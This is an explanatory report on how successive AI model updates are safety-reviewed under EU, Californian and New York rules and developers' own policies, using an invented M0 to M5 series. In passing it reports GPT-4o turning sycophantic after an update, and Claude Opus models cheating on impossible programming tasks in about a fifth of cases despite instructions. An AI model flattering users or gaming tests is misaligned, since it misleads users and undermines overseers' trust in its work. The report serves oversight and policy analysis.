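# How successive AI model updates are reviewed: as one project or as separate releases

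## How AI models are updated and where review comes in

Safety review of an AI model takes place before its release. The developer or an outside party tests whether the model could help cause serious harm, and the developer then decides whether to release it. Developers keep changing their models after the first release, and most of these changes are small compared with the work of building the model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

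A reviewer can assess each release in such a run separately, asking how much danger it adds, or treat the whole run as one project, asking how much the model has changed since it was last examined thoroughly. The two approaches may give different answers, because every release can pass its own review while the changes add up to something nobody approved.

### Training and retraining

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes on examples.

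The first round is pre-training. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, from which it picks up general knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Engineers measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), pre-training is often the stage that uses the most computation and data. But developers now also spend a good deal on later stages.

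Post-training then turns the raw "base model" into something useful. Most of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of material. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. In distillation, a third method, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

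Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training. Each saved state, called a checkpoint, serves as a backup and as a possible starting point for further training. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an update that began from a checkpoint. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took a base checkpoint of its previous model, V3.1-Terminus, and added a method of handling long texts that needs less computation. It first froze the existing weights and trained only the new component, for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Then it unfroze everything and trained for another 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. An experimental version, post-trained by the same strategy as V3.1-Terminus, performed about as well as that model. The final V3.2 performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-5, and DeepSeek credits the difference largely to more reinforcement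 learning, with a post-training budget more than 10% as large as the pre-training budget. Nearly a trillion tokens of further training therefore left the model's abilities roughly unchanged, while a later stage changed them a lot. These are mostly the developer's own measurements, but they suggest that an update shouldn't be judged by the amount of data used to train it.

Sometimes a developer trains a new model from scratch. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a new pre-training run with a changed architecture. The larger of its two models has 1.6 trillion weights, compared with V3.2's 671 billion, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 35 times as many as V3.2's continued training used. DeepSeek still carried over V3.2's training pipeline, adapting it to the new model.

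DeepSeek-V4 is also a good example of merging, in which a developer combines several trained models into one. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trained one final model to imitate all *N* of them, by making the following quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\right)$$

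Here $\pi_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that the final model assigns to its possible outputs, and $\pi_{E_i}$ for those of specialist *i*. The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far the first set of probabilities departs from the second, and $w_i$ is the importance that the developer attaches to that specialist. The final model writes its own text, and the specialists' probabilities for that same text supply the correction. (A cruder kind of merging simply averages the weights of several models.)

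All of these methods except the fresh start build on an existing model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, continual fine-tuning is attractive because it spares the developer another full pre-training run and lets capabilities "accumulate across successive training rounds". An update is any change to a released model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, further training or retraining. A series is a model and all the updates the same developer derives from it.

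### Changes that leave the weights alone

People usually use AI models through a system, in which the developer combines one or more models with instructions, tools, filters and an interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. A developer can change the system without changing any model's weights.

In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) distinguish modifications that change a model's weights from those that don't. The first group includes all forms of fine-tuning; unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a model; and pruning and quantisation, which shrink the model by deleting parts of it or storing its numbers less precisely. The second group includes better prompts, access to tools, software that organises the model's work ("scaffolding") and different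 ways of sampling its answers, all of which may improve performance on some tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues also put a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations in this group, reasoning that it changes what the model reads rather than the model itself.

The distinction is clear in principle but less useful to a user, who sees only behaviour. In March and April 2026, the developer Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, and users complained that the quality of its work had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasons before answering, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model) that capped the length of its replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude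 Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that the model's weights were unaffected. Anthropic had tested the length cap for several weeks without finding any harm. It later ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop for two different models.

Models with the same weights can also have different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights. Fable, which is on general release, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and Anthropic limits direct access to vetted users. Reviewers have to turn the safeguards off to test what the weights can do, but keep them on to test what the public can get from the product. Anthropic tested with them on or off depending on the question.

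### The release decision and the full assessment

A release decision is the choice to give users a particular checkpoint with particular safeguards around it. OpenAI has described one such decision from April 2025, about an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and it released the update.

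The update reached everyone on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model had become markedly sycophantic. OpenAI edited the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous weights, which took around 24 hours.

Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake was that together they may have been enough to cause the problem. The case involved a personality flaw rather than a dangerous ability, and the changes were combined in a single update rather than accumulating over several. Even so, OpenAI tested the changes both separately and together and missed their combined effect.

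Before a major release the testing goes much further. A full assessment is the complete set of safety tests, together with the judgement about risk, that has to precede such a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body whose members include leading developers, describes the part of it that deals with dangerous capabilities, such as helping somebody to build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Three sorts of test are common:

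- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores with those of a model that has already been through evaluation. If the new model does consistently worse at biology than one the developer judged safe to release, that is evidence that it is safe too.
- A bottleneck assessment looks for a specific skill whose absence holds attackers back. If novices fail because they cannot follow laboratory procedures, the testers find out whether the model can talk them through.
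- A threat simulation runs a large part of the attack in a safe form. One group of novices works with the model and another without it, and the testers compare how often each succeeds.

Experts then interpret the results, often by asking whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. The answer can be uncertain even after a great deal of work. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held this view "with some uncertainty". The document containing that judgement is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from cybersecurity to the model's own welfare. It draws on work by outside testers as well as Anthropic's staff.

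Nobody could do all this for every checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that a relative capability assessment, which is mostly automated, takes days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings are worrying. Threat simulations require so many resources that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model, and it suggests running them periodically instead of tying them to particular releases. Suppose, hypothetically, that DeepSeek had saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps during the 15,000-step main stage of V3.2's continued training. Bottleneck testing for that one stage of one update would take 30 weeks if each of the 15 checkpoints took two weeks and they were tested one after another.

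Testers would also learn little from much of that effort. Benchmark results from an early checkpoint may be uninformative, because the model has not yet had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities. Most checkpoints never reach users, so Anthropic reports results from the final ones unless it specifies otherwise. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that some dangers arise before release, since a model might act unexpectedly inside the company or somebody might steal its weights during training.

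Between full assessments, developers usually compromise by running a lighter check that is quicker and mostly automated. The Forum considers relative capability assessments often sufficient for a model that improves only incrementally. This is a reasonable way to use scarce testers, provided that someone tracks the total improvement across updates.

### An invented series, M0 to M5

A hypothetical numerical example illustrates the difficulty. A developer trains a model, M0, with 8×10^25 FLOP and gives it a full assessment. M0 scores 50 on a test of a dangerous capability, for which the threshold is 65. The developer then releases five updates, M1 to M5, two months apart, each built on the previous model. Each update adds 8×10^24 FLOP of training, which is 10% of what M0 took, and raises the score by 4 points. It also multiplies effective compute by 1.35. Effective compute is the amount of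 computation that the old training methods would have needed for the same result. Each score has a standard error of 2 points, which is the typical size of the chance error in one measurement.

| Model | Months after M0 | Training added (FLOP) | Effective compute, relative to the model before | Score (threshold 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | 0 | – | – | 50 |
| M1 | 2 | 8×10^24 | ×1.35 | 54 |
| M2 | 4 | 8×10^24 | ×1.35 | 58 |
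| M3 | 6 | 8×10^24 | ×1.35 | 62 |
| M4 | 8 | 8×10^24 | ×1.35 | 66 |
| M5 | 10 | 8×10^24 | ×1.35 | 70 |

Parts of this example are realistic. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, which is nearly the same pace. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was over 10% of the cost of pre-training, so a 10% step seems ordinary. The factor of 1.35 and the steady 4 points keep the arithmetic simple, and a real series would be less regular.

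M4 scores 66, which is over the threshold, but the only full assessment in the series took place eight months earlier, on a model that scored 50. No single row of the table is alarming on its own. M4 received the same modest amount of extra training as M1, and its score rose by the same 4 points.

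## When a changed model counts as a new one in law

Whether M4 needs a new review depends partly on whether the law treats it as a new model or as a later state of M0. For a developer's own updates, the European Union's test is where the model's training began, while California's is how much the model has changed. The same series can therefore count as one model in the EU and several in California, and being classed as a new model has different consequences in each place.

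### The developer's own updates in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, as large language models can. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, and most must also keep technical documentation. Providers of the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the dangers their models pose to the public. M0 would belong to this group, since the Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

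The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out where one model ends and the next begins. Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run. Anything that the provider, or someone it hires, later develops from that run is part of the same model, whether before or after release. M1 to M5 therefore all count as the same model as M0, even if they can do much more.

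The provider's duties run for the model's whole life, so they still apply to the developer of M4 even though M4 doesn't count as a new model. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate that risk continuously, and the Commission expects more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The provider must also keep documentation up to date. However, the release of M4 doesn't automatically require a full assessment, and the details are left to a separate Code of Practice.

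The European Commission reads "model" broadly because developers distil, shrink and merge their models in an interlinked process with no obvious dividing points. In its answers to frequently asked questions, it adds that companies often make small changes after release, and sometimes retrain a model heavily and sell the result under a new name. It currently finds it hard to draw a good line between modifications that matter and those that don't, so "for now" it counts every version that a provider derives from one pre-training run as one model, which at least gives legal certainty. It accepts that a release companies advertise as new may not be a new model, and that settling the question may take unpublished details about training.

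A few months earlier, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed that a provider's own update to a systemic-risk model would create a "distinct model" if it used more than about 3×10^24 FLOP. Each update in the M series uses 8×10^24, so the draft would have treated the series as six models and required a separate risk assessment for each. The final text treats it as one model under continuous assessment. This rule is harder to game because a developer gains nothing by splitting one large project into five small ones, but it no longer guarantees that anyone will assess M4 individually.

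Counting as the "same model" eases a provider's obligations in one respect. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this grace period covers the model throughout its life. The Commission acknowledges that a model released now may still benefit. If M0 had come out in July 2025, M5 would have followed in May 2026, and its developer could still have waited to comply. A competitor releasing a newly pre-trained model that May would have had to comply immediately.

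The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines. It has also reserved the right to amend or withdraw the guidelines. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) listed no revision as of 1 May 2026.

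### When another company changes the model

A downstream modifier is someone other than the original developer who changes a model, such as a firm that fine-tunes an openly available model for legal work. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who carries the duties in such cases. In the European Commission's view, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission borrows this idea from the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type.

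Since "significant" is hard to measure, the Commission offers an indicator. A modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For M0, the threshold is about 2.7×10^25 FLOP.

Modifiers often don't know how much computation the original developer used. If they cannot reasonably estimate it either, they use a fixed value:

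- For an original model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^22.

The Commission expects a modification on this scale to visibly change how the model behaves, which regulators and other businesses need to know about. It will probably also involve a lot of new data, which raises copyright questions. The original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in systemic risk when it made its own assessment.

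The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more computation. A single fixed number would catch minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones. The April draft used fixed numbers, and for a model the size of M0 the final threshold is about eight times higher than the draft's.

Once a changed model counts as new, the modifier's duties depend on whether the original had systemic risk. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the duties cover only the modification, that is, what the modifier changed and what new data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties for such models, including risk assessment.

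The European Commission thinks that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and it presents this as an advantage. In a question-and-answer page on the guidelines, it calls the threshold high and explains that this spares most people who fine-tune models from the duties of a provider.

Computation may be a poor measure of what a modification does. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), compliance professionals who advise or work in companies that build on such models, argue that some modifications need little computation but still substantially change a model's behaviour and risks. They also doubt that downstream firms can estimate the computation figures. DeepSeek's V3.2, which the company says improved mainly through reinforcement learning, supports the first point. If that stage used little more than a tenth as much computation as pre-training,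 a downstream company could do the same to somebody else's model and stay well below the one-third threshold.

The one-third threshold is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, and a modifier below the threshold may still meet that test. But a company planning its budget will look at the number, and the Commission chose a number because companies can check it.

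Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface. The customer supplies the data and the developer keeps the weights, so it may be unclear which of them is the modifier. The European Commission would decide such cases individually, and considers control over the weights an important factor. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the one-third test doesn't apply.

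### Whether successive modifications add up

Now suppose that M0's developer stops after M0 and a downstream company makes all five updates. The guidelines contain no rule on adding up the computation used for successive updates. Paragraph 63 compares the computation used for "the modification", in the singular, with that used to train "the original model". There are at least three ways to apply this, and the table gives the resulting percentages.

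| Update | By itself, against M0 | By itself, against the model before | Running total, against M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| M2 | 10% | 9.1% | 20% |
| M3 | 10% | 8.3% | 30% |
| M4 | 10% | 7.7% | 40% |
| M5 | 10% | 7.1% | 50% |

If each update is assessed separately, the company never becomes a provider, and it could continue in 10% steps for years. If "the original model" means the one immediately before, each equal step is a smaller share of the base than the last, because the base keeps growing. The updates cross the one-third threshold only when they are added together, at M4.

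The singular wording favours the first reading. So does the Commission's April draft, under which a downstream modifier would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original training and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. The Commission evidently knew how to write a rule that adds compute together, and the final test for downstream modifiers contains no such rule.

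The purpose of the test favours the running total. The Commission wants to catch modifiers whose model differs significantly from the one the original provider assessed, and M4 differs from M0 by the same amount whether the company made the changes in one step or four. The annex to the guidelines also supports this reading, since the computation behind existing weights counts towards the cumulative total of a new model that starts from them. That rule doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns the size of the whole model rather than the size of a modification, but it would be odd to count all earlier training for one purpose and not the other.

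On balance, the text permits a company to count each update separately, but the Commission would have a reasonable case against a company that did so to stay below the threshold. The Commission's later FAQ repeats the one-third test without resolving this question.

A company that cannot find out or estimate M0's training computation must use the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^24 FLOP, because M0 has systemic risk. M1 alone used more than twice that much, so the company becomes a provider at its first update. A competitor that can find out or estimate that figure might never become one, even if it makes identical changes. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out how much computation the original model used, and developers help them considerably by publishing it.

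Even where the figure is available, there is some slack, because the Commission accepts an estimate of training computation that is accurate to within 30%. Estimates of 6.5×10^25 and 1.1×10^26 FLOP for M0 would both be within that margin. On the running total, a modifier who used the lower estimate would cross the line at M3, while one who used the higher estimate wouldn't cross it until M5.

Updates are harder to add up when they come from different companies. If four firms in turn each add 10% of M0's original training to the previous firm's model, the final model has had 40% more training than M0, but no firm has reached the one-third threshold. The original provider isn't responsible for the result either, because the lifecycle rule covers only its own work. So nobody has a provider's duties for the final model unless the Commission steps in on the ground that one firm's change was significant.

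### The American approach

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the largest models by training computation. These developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

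The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so in effect they write the definition themselves. Smaller frontier developers needn't publish a framework, so for them the phrase has only its ordinary meaning.

This approach has some merit, because a developer knows far more than a legislator about which changes affect its models, it has to follow the framework it publishes, and critics can compare one company's criterion with another's. But the developer also decides whether to count small changes cumulatively. If M0 had been large enough to fall under the law from the start, its developer could have promised a new report whenever a release scored at least 10 points higher than the previous one. It would then have published a report for M0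 and none for the five updates, although M5 scores 20 points higher than M0.

In the EU, if M4 counts as the same model as M0, the provider's duties continue to apply. In California, if M4 is neither new nor substantially modified, the developer does not have to publish a new report, though its safety framework still applies to M4 and a large developer must review that framework every year. A company active in both places has no reason to argue for consistency. It can correctly tell the Commission that M4 is a version of M0, and use much the same description in California to justify not publishing a new report.

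New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, originally took a different approach. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. Because the review was due every year regardless of what counted as a new model, developers could not have postponed it by splitting a project into small releases. However, the review could still have come up to a year after an important release. Lawmakers have since revised the act to resemble California's law, so the earlier text is now more useful as an example of a possible rule than as a guide to current law.

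### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act does define "substantial modification", but for something else: high-risk AI systems. These are systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, education or law enforcement, or for safety functions in regulated products. Before one goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if it satisfies both of these conditions:

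1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

Under Recital 128 and Article 43(4), the modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment, but the Blue Guide allows the provider to skip tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

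This is closer to what a safety reviewer would want than the pre-training rule or the one-third test, because it compares the effects of a change with an earlier assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank that had support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, explains why it doesn't transfer easily to general-purpose systems. Those systems generally have no initial conformity assessment and no single intended purpose, so there is no baseline for the comparison.

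Even where there is a baseline, it can be hard to tell whether a change is substantial. CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose recruitment software ranks job applicants. The retailer periodically retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, and its accuracy drifts slightly between demographic groups. The retraining looks like maintenance, but it may affect compliance. In a variant of the example, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer version, which significantly changes the accuracy of its predictions. Whether this change is substantial depends on what the vendor foresaw in the first assessment, so vendors have an incentive to define that assessment broadly enough to cover later changes.

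The second variant matters for the M series. Suppose the recruitment software runs on M0 and the vendor switches to M4. Under the Commission's guidelines, M4 counts as the same model as M0, but the software around it may have become a new system that needs a new assessment. These results are consistent because one concerns the model and the other concerns the software. However, the vendor may be the one who has to notice the change, despite knowing much less than the developer about how M4 differs from M0.

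CERRE also describes a hospital with several connected systems. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another later uses that estimate to set how sensitively it monitors the patient on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer data, within limits the provider declared in advance, and the system becomes more accurate for elderly patients. This recalibration is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward monitor now receives scores with a different meaning and may work less well, even though nobody has changed it. The problem is similar to that of the M series, except that the effects spread across systems instead of building up over time.

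### Four difficult cases

The developer might also distill M3 by training a small student model on its outputs. If the student began as a cut-down copy of M3's weights, it descends from M0's pre-training run and is the same model in the EU. If it began with random weights and learned its general abilities from a large body of text that included M3's outputs, the developer has arguably carried out a new pre-training run, and the student is a new model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make the boundary hard to draw, but doesn't say whether a student is a new model. It also lets the developer leave the teacher's training out of the student's cumulative total, so a capable student may have a low total.

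California has a similar gap. A student whose own training stays below the frontier threshold isn't a frontier model, and calling it a modified M3 would be a stretch because M3's weights haven't changed. Under the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Endal and colleagues report that researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg classify distillation as a substantial modification.

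If the developer fine-tunes M0 separately for programming and for biology and then merges the results, the EU treats everything as one model because both branches come from the same pre-training run. If the developer merges models from two different runs, the guidelines don't settle which model's lifecycle the merged model continues.

The annex to the guidelines requires a model's cumulative total to include the computation behind all the merged weights. This suggests that when a downstream modifier merges separately trained branches, the training of the branches counts as part of the modification too. The merge alone takes so little computation that it would never approach the one-third threshold, but four branches at 10% each would total 40%. A company that trained four branches side by side and merged them would therefore find it harder to argue that they should be counted separately than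 one that made the same four updates in sequence.

Suppose a developer trains a replacement for its model M0 from scratch and sells it as "M0, improved". The EU rule handles this case well because the name is irrelevant. A new large pre-training run by the same provider starts a new model, which needs its own documentation and risk assessment and can't use the old model's grace period. The change is hard to detect, however, since customers see only the model's name and behaviour. On a natural reading, SB 53 also requires a report, because a model trained from scratch is a new frontier model whatever the developer calls it.

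If a developer releases M3 again as "N1" with unchanged weights, it is still the same model under EU law, and California has no obvious ground for asking for a report. This result is less satisfactory when the safeguards differ, as they do between Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Those two products are one model under the Commission's reading, so any difference in risk has to be identified in the continuous assessment.

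A reseller that puts its own brand on somebody else's model hasn't modified it. Endal and colleagues describe an IT firm that sells chatbots built on GPT-4 under a new name, with its own prompts and access to clients' documents. The firm concluded that it was not the provider of a general-purpose model. Under Article 25, however, a company that rebrands a high-risk system as its own product can become its provider without changing anything else.

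## What triggers a fresh assessment

Neither the EU guidelines nor California's law settles when M4 needs a fresh full assessment. In practice, that depends on the trigger, a stated condition that makes a new assessment necessary.

Developers began publishing conditions for a fresh assessment in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had safety policies for their most advanced models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the non-profit AI safety organisation METR, found that nine of them included provisions on how often to evaluate models. Triggers differ in what they measure and in the starting point they use. A developer that measures change from its previous release checks only whether the latest update was large. Small updates add up only if the developer measures all change since the last full assessment.

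### Five kinds of trigger

A trigger can depend on any of these:

- Training input added. The developer reassesses the model after a set amount of further training, measured in data, FLOP or effective compute.
- Time elapsed. The developer reassesses the model after a set period, which serves as a rough substitute for improvements that nobody can measure well.
- A test result. A lighter check shows that the model's score has risen by a set amount or reached a set level.
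- A change in deployment. The developer gives the model new tools, opens it to more people or publishes its weights.
- A fixed calendar. At regular intervals the developer assesses everything it has released, whatever has or hasn't changed.

The table applies three sample rules to the invented series, in which only M0 had a full assessment.

| Sample rule | Counted from the previous release | Counted from the last full assessment (M0) |
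|---|---|---|
| Effective compute rises fourfold | Never (×1.35 each time) | M5 (about ×4.5) |
| Six months pass | Never (two months each time) | M3 (six months) |
| Score rises by 10 points | Never (4 points each time) | M3 (12 points) |

Changes in deployment can accumulate in the same way, even if the weights don't change. Suppose the developer gives M0 web search one month, lets it run code the next, and then lets it reason for longer before answering. Each version may look only slightly different from the one before, but the final product is much more useful to an attacker than the one the developer assessed.

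A fixed calendar, like the annual review in New York's original bill, removes the need to choose a starting point, but the examination may come late. If a developer examines its models every January and July, a model that crosses a threshold in February may go unexamined until July.

A fixed score threshold also avoids having to choose an earlier model for comparison. If the developer promises a full assessment of any model that scores at least 60, M3 needs one because it scored 62. But someone has to run the test on every update, and the test has to measure the right thing.

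Counting from the last full assessment works only if lighter checks don't reset the count. A developer that resets it after each lighter check is in effect counting from the previous release.

### Anthropic's earlier rule

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a trigger that counted from the last full assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first made a preliminary assessment, to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. It was if it met either of these conditions:

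1. It did notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, by an amount equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute.
2. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out its capabilities, such as better prompts and scaffolding, had accumulated.

Anthropic defined the fourfold condition by performance, as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same gain, rather than by the computation actually used. The company measured the other condition in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and prompting. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise the policy required no further testing.

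As in the table, the six-month condition applies at M3. The fourfold condition applies at M5, because 1.35^4 is about 3.3 and 1.35^5 is about 4.5.

A trigger based on raw computation would have led to a fresh assessment much later. M5 has had 1.2×10^26 FLOP of training in total, only 1.5 times as much as M0. At 8×10^24 FLOP per update, reaching four times M0's total would take 30 updates, or five years.

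Even with the correct starting point, a developer can release models that are over the threshold without a full assessment. M3 scores 62 on its full assessment, still below the threshold of 65, and the assessment resets the counts of both time and effective compute. The next one isn't due until month 12, and M5 has only 1.8 times the effective compute of M3, which is too little to trigger one sooner. In the meantime the developer releases M4 and M5, both over the threshold.

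Anthropic's policy dealt with this by requiring a safety margin. Assessors had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible post-training methods made surprising advances. They also had to forecast informally whether further training would improve the results before the next round of testing. With M3's score rising by 2 points a month, its assessors could have forecast 74 by month 12, so they could hardly have called it safely below 65. If Anthropic couldn't make the required case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. If a model was just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. A cumulative trigger therefore needs a margin at least as large as the improvement expected before it next applies.

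Shortening the interval would also help, and Anthropic's was originally three months. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and that the delay had improved their quality. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, which was a fair reason, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability altogether. But the longer interval can delay assessments in a fast-moving series. With a three-month interval, assessments of the M series would have been due at months 3, 6 and 9, and the last would have covered M4 a month after its release. The six-month interval delays M4's assessment until month 12.

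### The Claude Opus 4.1 case

In August 2025, Anthropic applied the rule to an incremental update, Claude Opus 4.1. *System Card Addendum* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the model met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4, whose system card had appeared in May. Anthropic's policy therefore didn't require new evaluations. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that the whole testing process had been optional.

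Anthropic ran a lighter check anyway. It used only automated tests for dangerous capabilities, leaving out work that needed human participants, such as experiments with novices or attempts by experts to provoke dangerous behaviour. It did not arrange new pre-release tests with its government partners, and it gave low priority to tests on which models already scored too high for the results to be informative.

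Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed similarly. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 cybersecurity challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4, and an average of 18.4 out of 42 hard software problems, compared with 16.6. It scored 0.48 on novel questions in biological engineering, compared with 0.47 for Opus 4, with a margin of error of 0.09 for each. It did slightly worse on one virology task and several AI research tasks. In 1,160 simulated conversations with each model, most of them extreme scenarios, Opus 4.1 cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4.

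The check also turned up an error in the earlier assessment. One test measures how often the model cheats on impossible programming tasks after being told not to. Anthropic had originally reported 5% for Opus 4, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated 18% of the time, which would have looked like a sharp deterioration against the wrong figure but was almost unchanged from the correct one. Rerunning old tests on the earlier model is therefore worth some effort even when no trigger applies.

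An outsider can confirm that less than six months had passed, but not that the gain was less than fourfold, because the addendum gives test scores without a figure for effective compute. The scores make Anthropic's conclusion plausible, though the company was using its own measure to judge its own model.

We can learn little from the Opus 4.1 case about how accumulated changes are treated, because Opus 4 was both the previous version and the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. Those two baselines are always the same for the first update in a series and differ at the second. Since the lighter check on Opus 4.1 didn't reset the count, Anthropic would still have had to compare a further update with Opus 4, and the six-month period would have ended in November 2025.

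### Risk Reports

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this system with regular Risk Reports. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite welcomed the removal of some old requirements that they felt had been distorting the company's safety efforts.

Anthropic publishes system cards with new models, but it publishes Risk Reports on a separate schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, a Risk Report is due every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that are public on a "coverage date", which may be up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either by acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings or by automating research. The report describes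 the models' capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

An advantage of this fixed schedule is that smaller releases don't delay a report. The reports also consider the absolute level of risk, so Anthropic would have to explain why a model that scores 66 is acceptable, not just say that M4 scores only 4 points more than M3.

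The disadvantage is that a report may not cover a model until months after its release. Suppose M0's developer followed this policy and published a report every six months after M0's release. If the report at month 6 had a coverage date in month 5, it would cover M2 but not M3. M4 would first appear in the report at month 12, four months after its release. If reports came every three months, M4 would first appear at month 9, or still at month 12 if the month 9 report's coverage date fell before M4's release.

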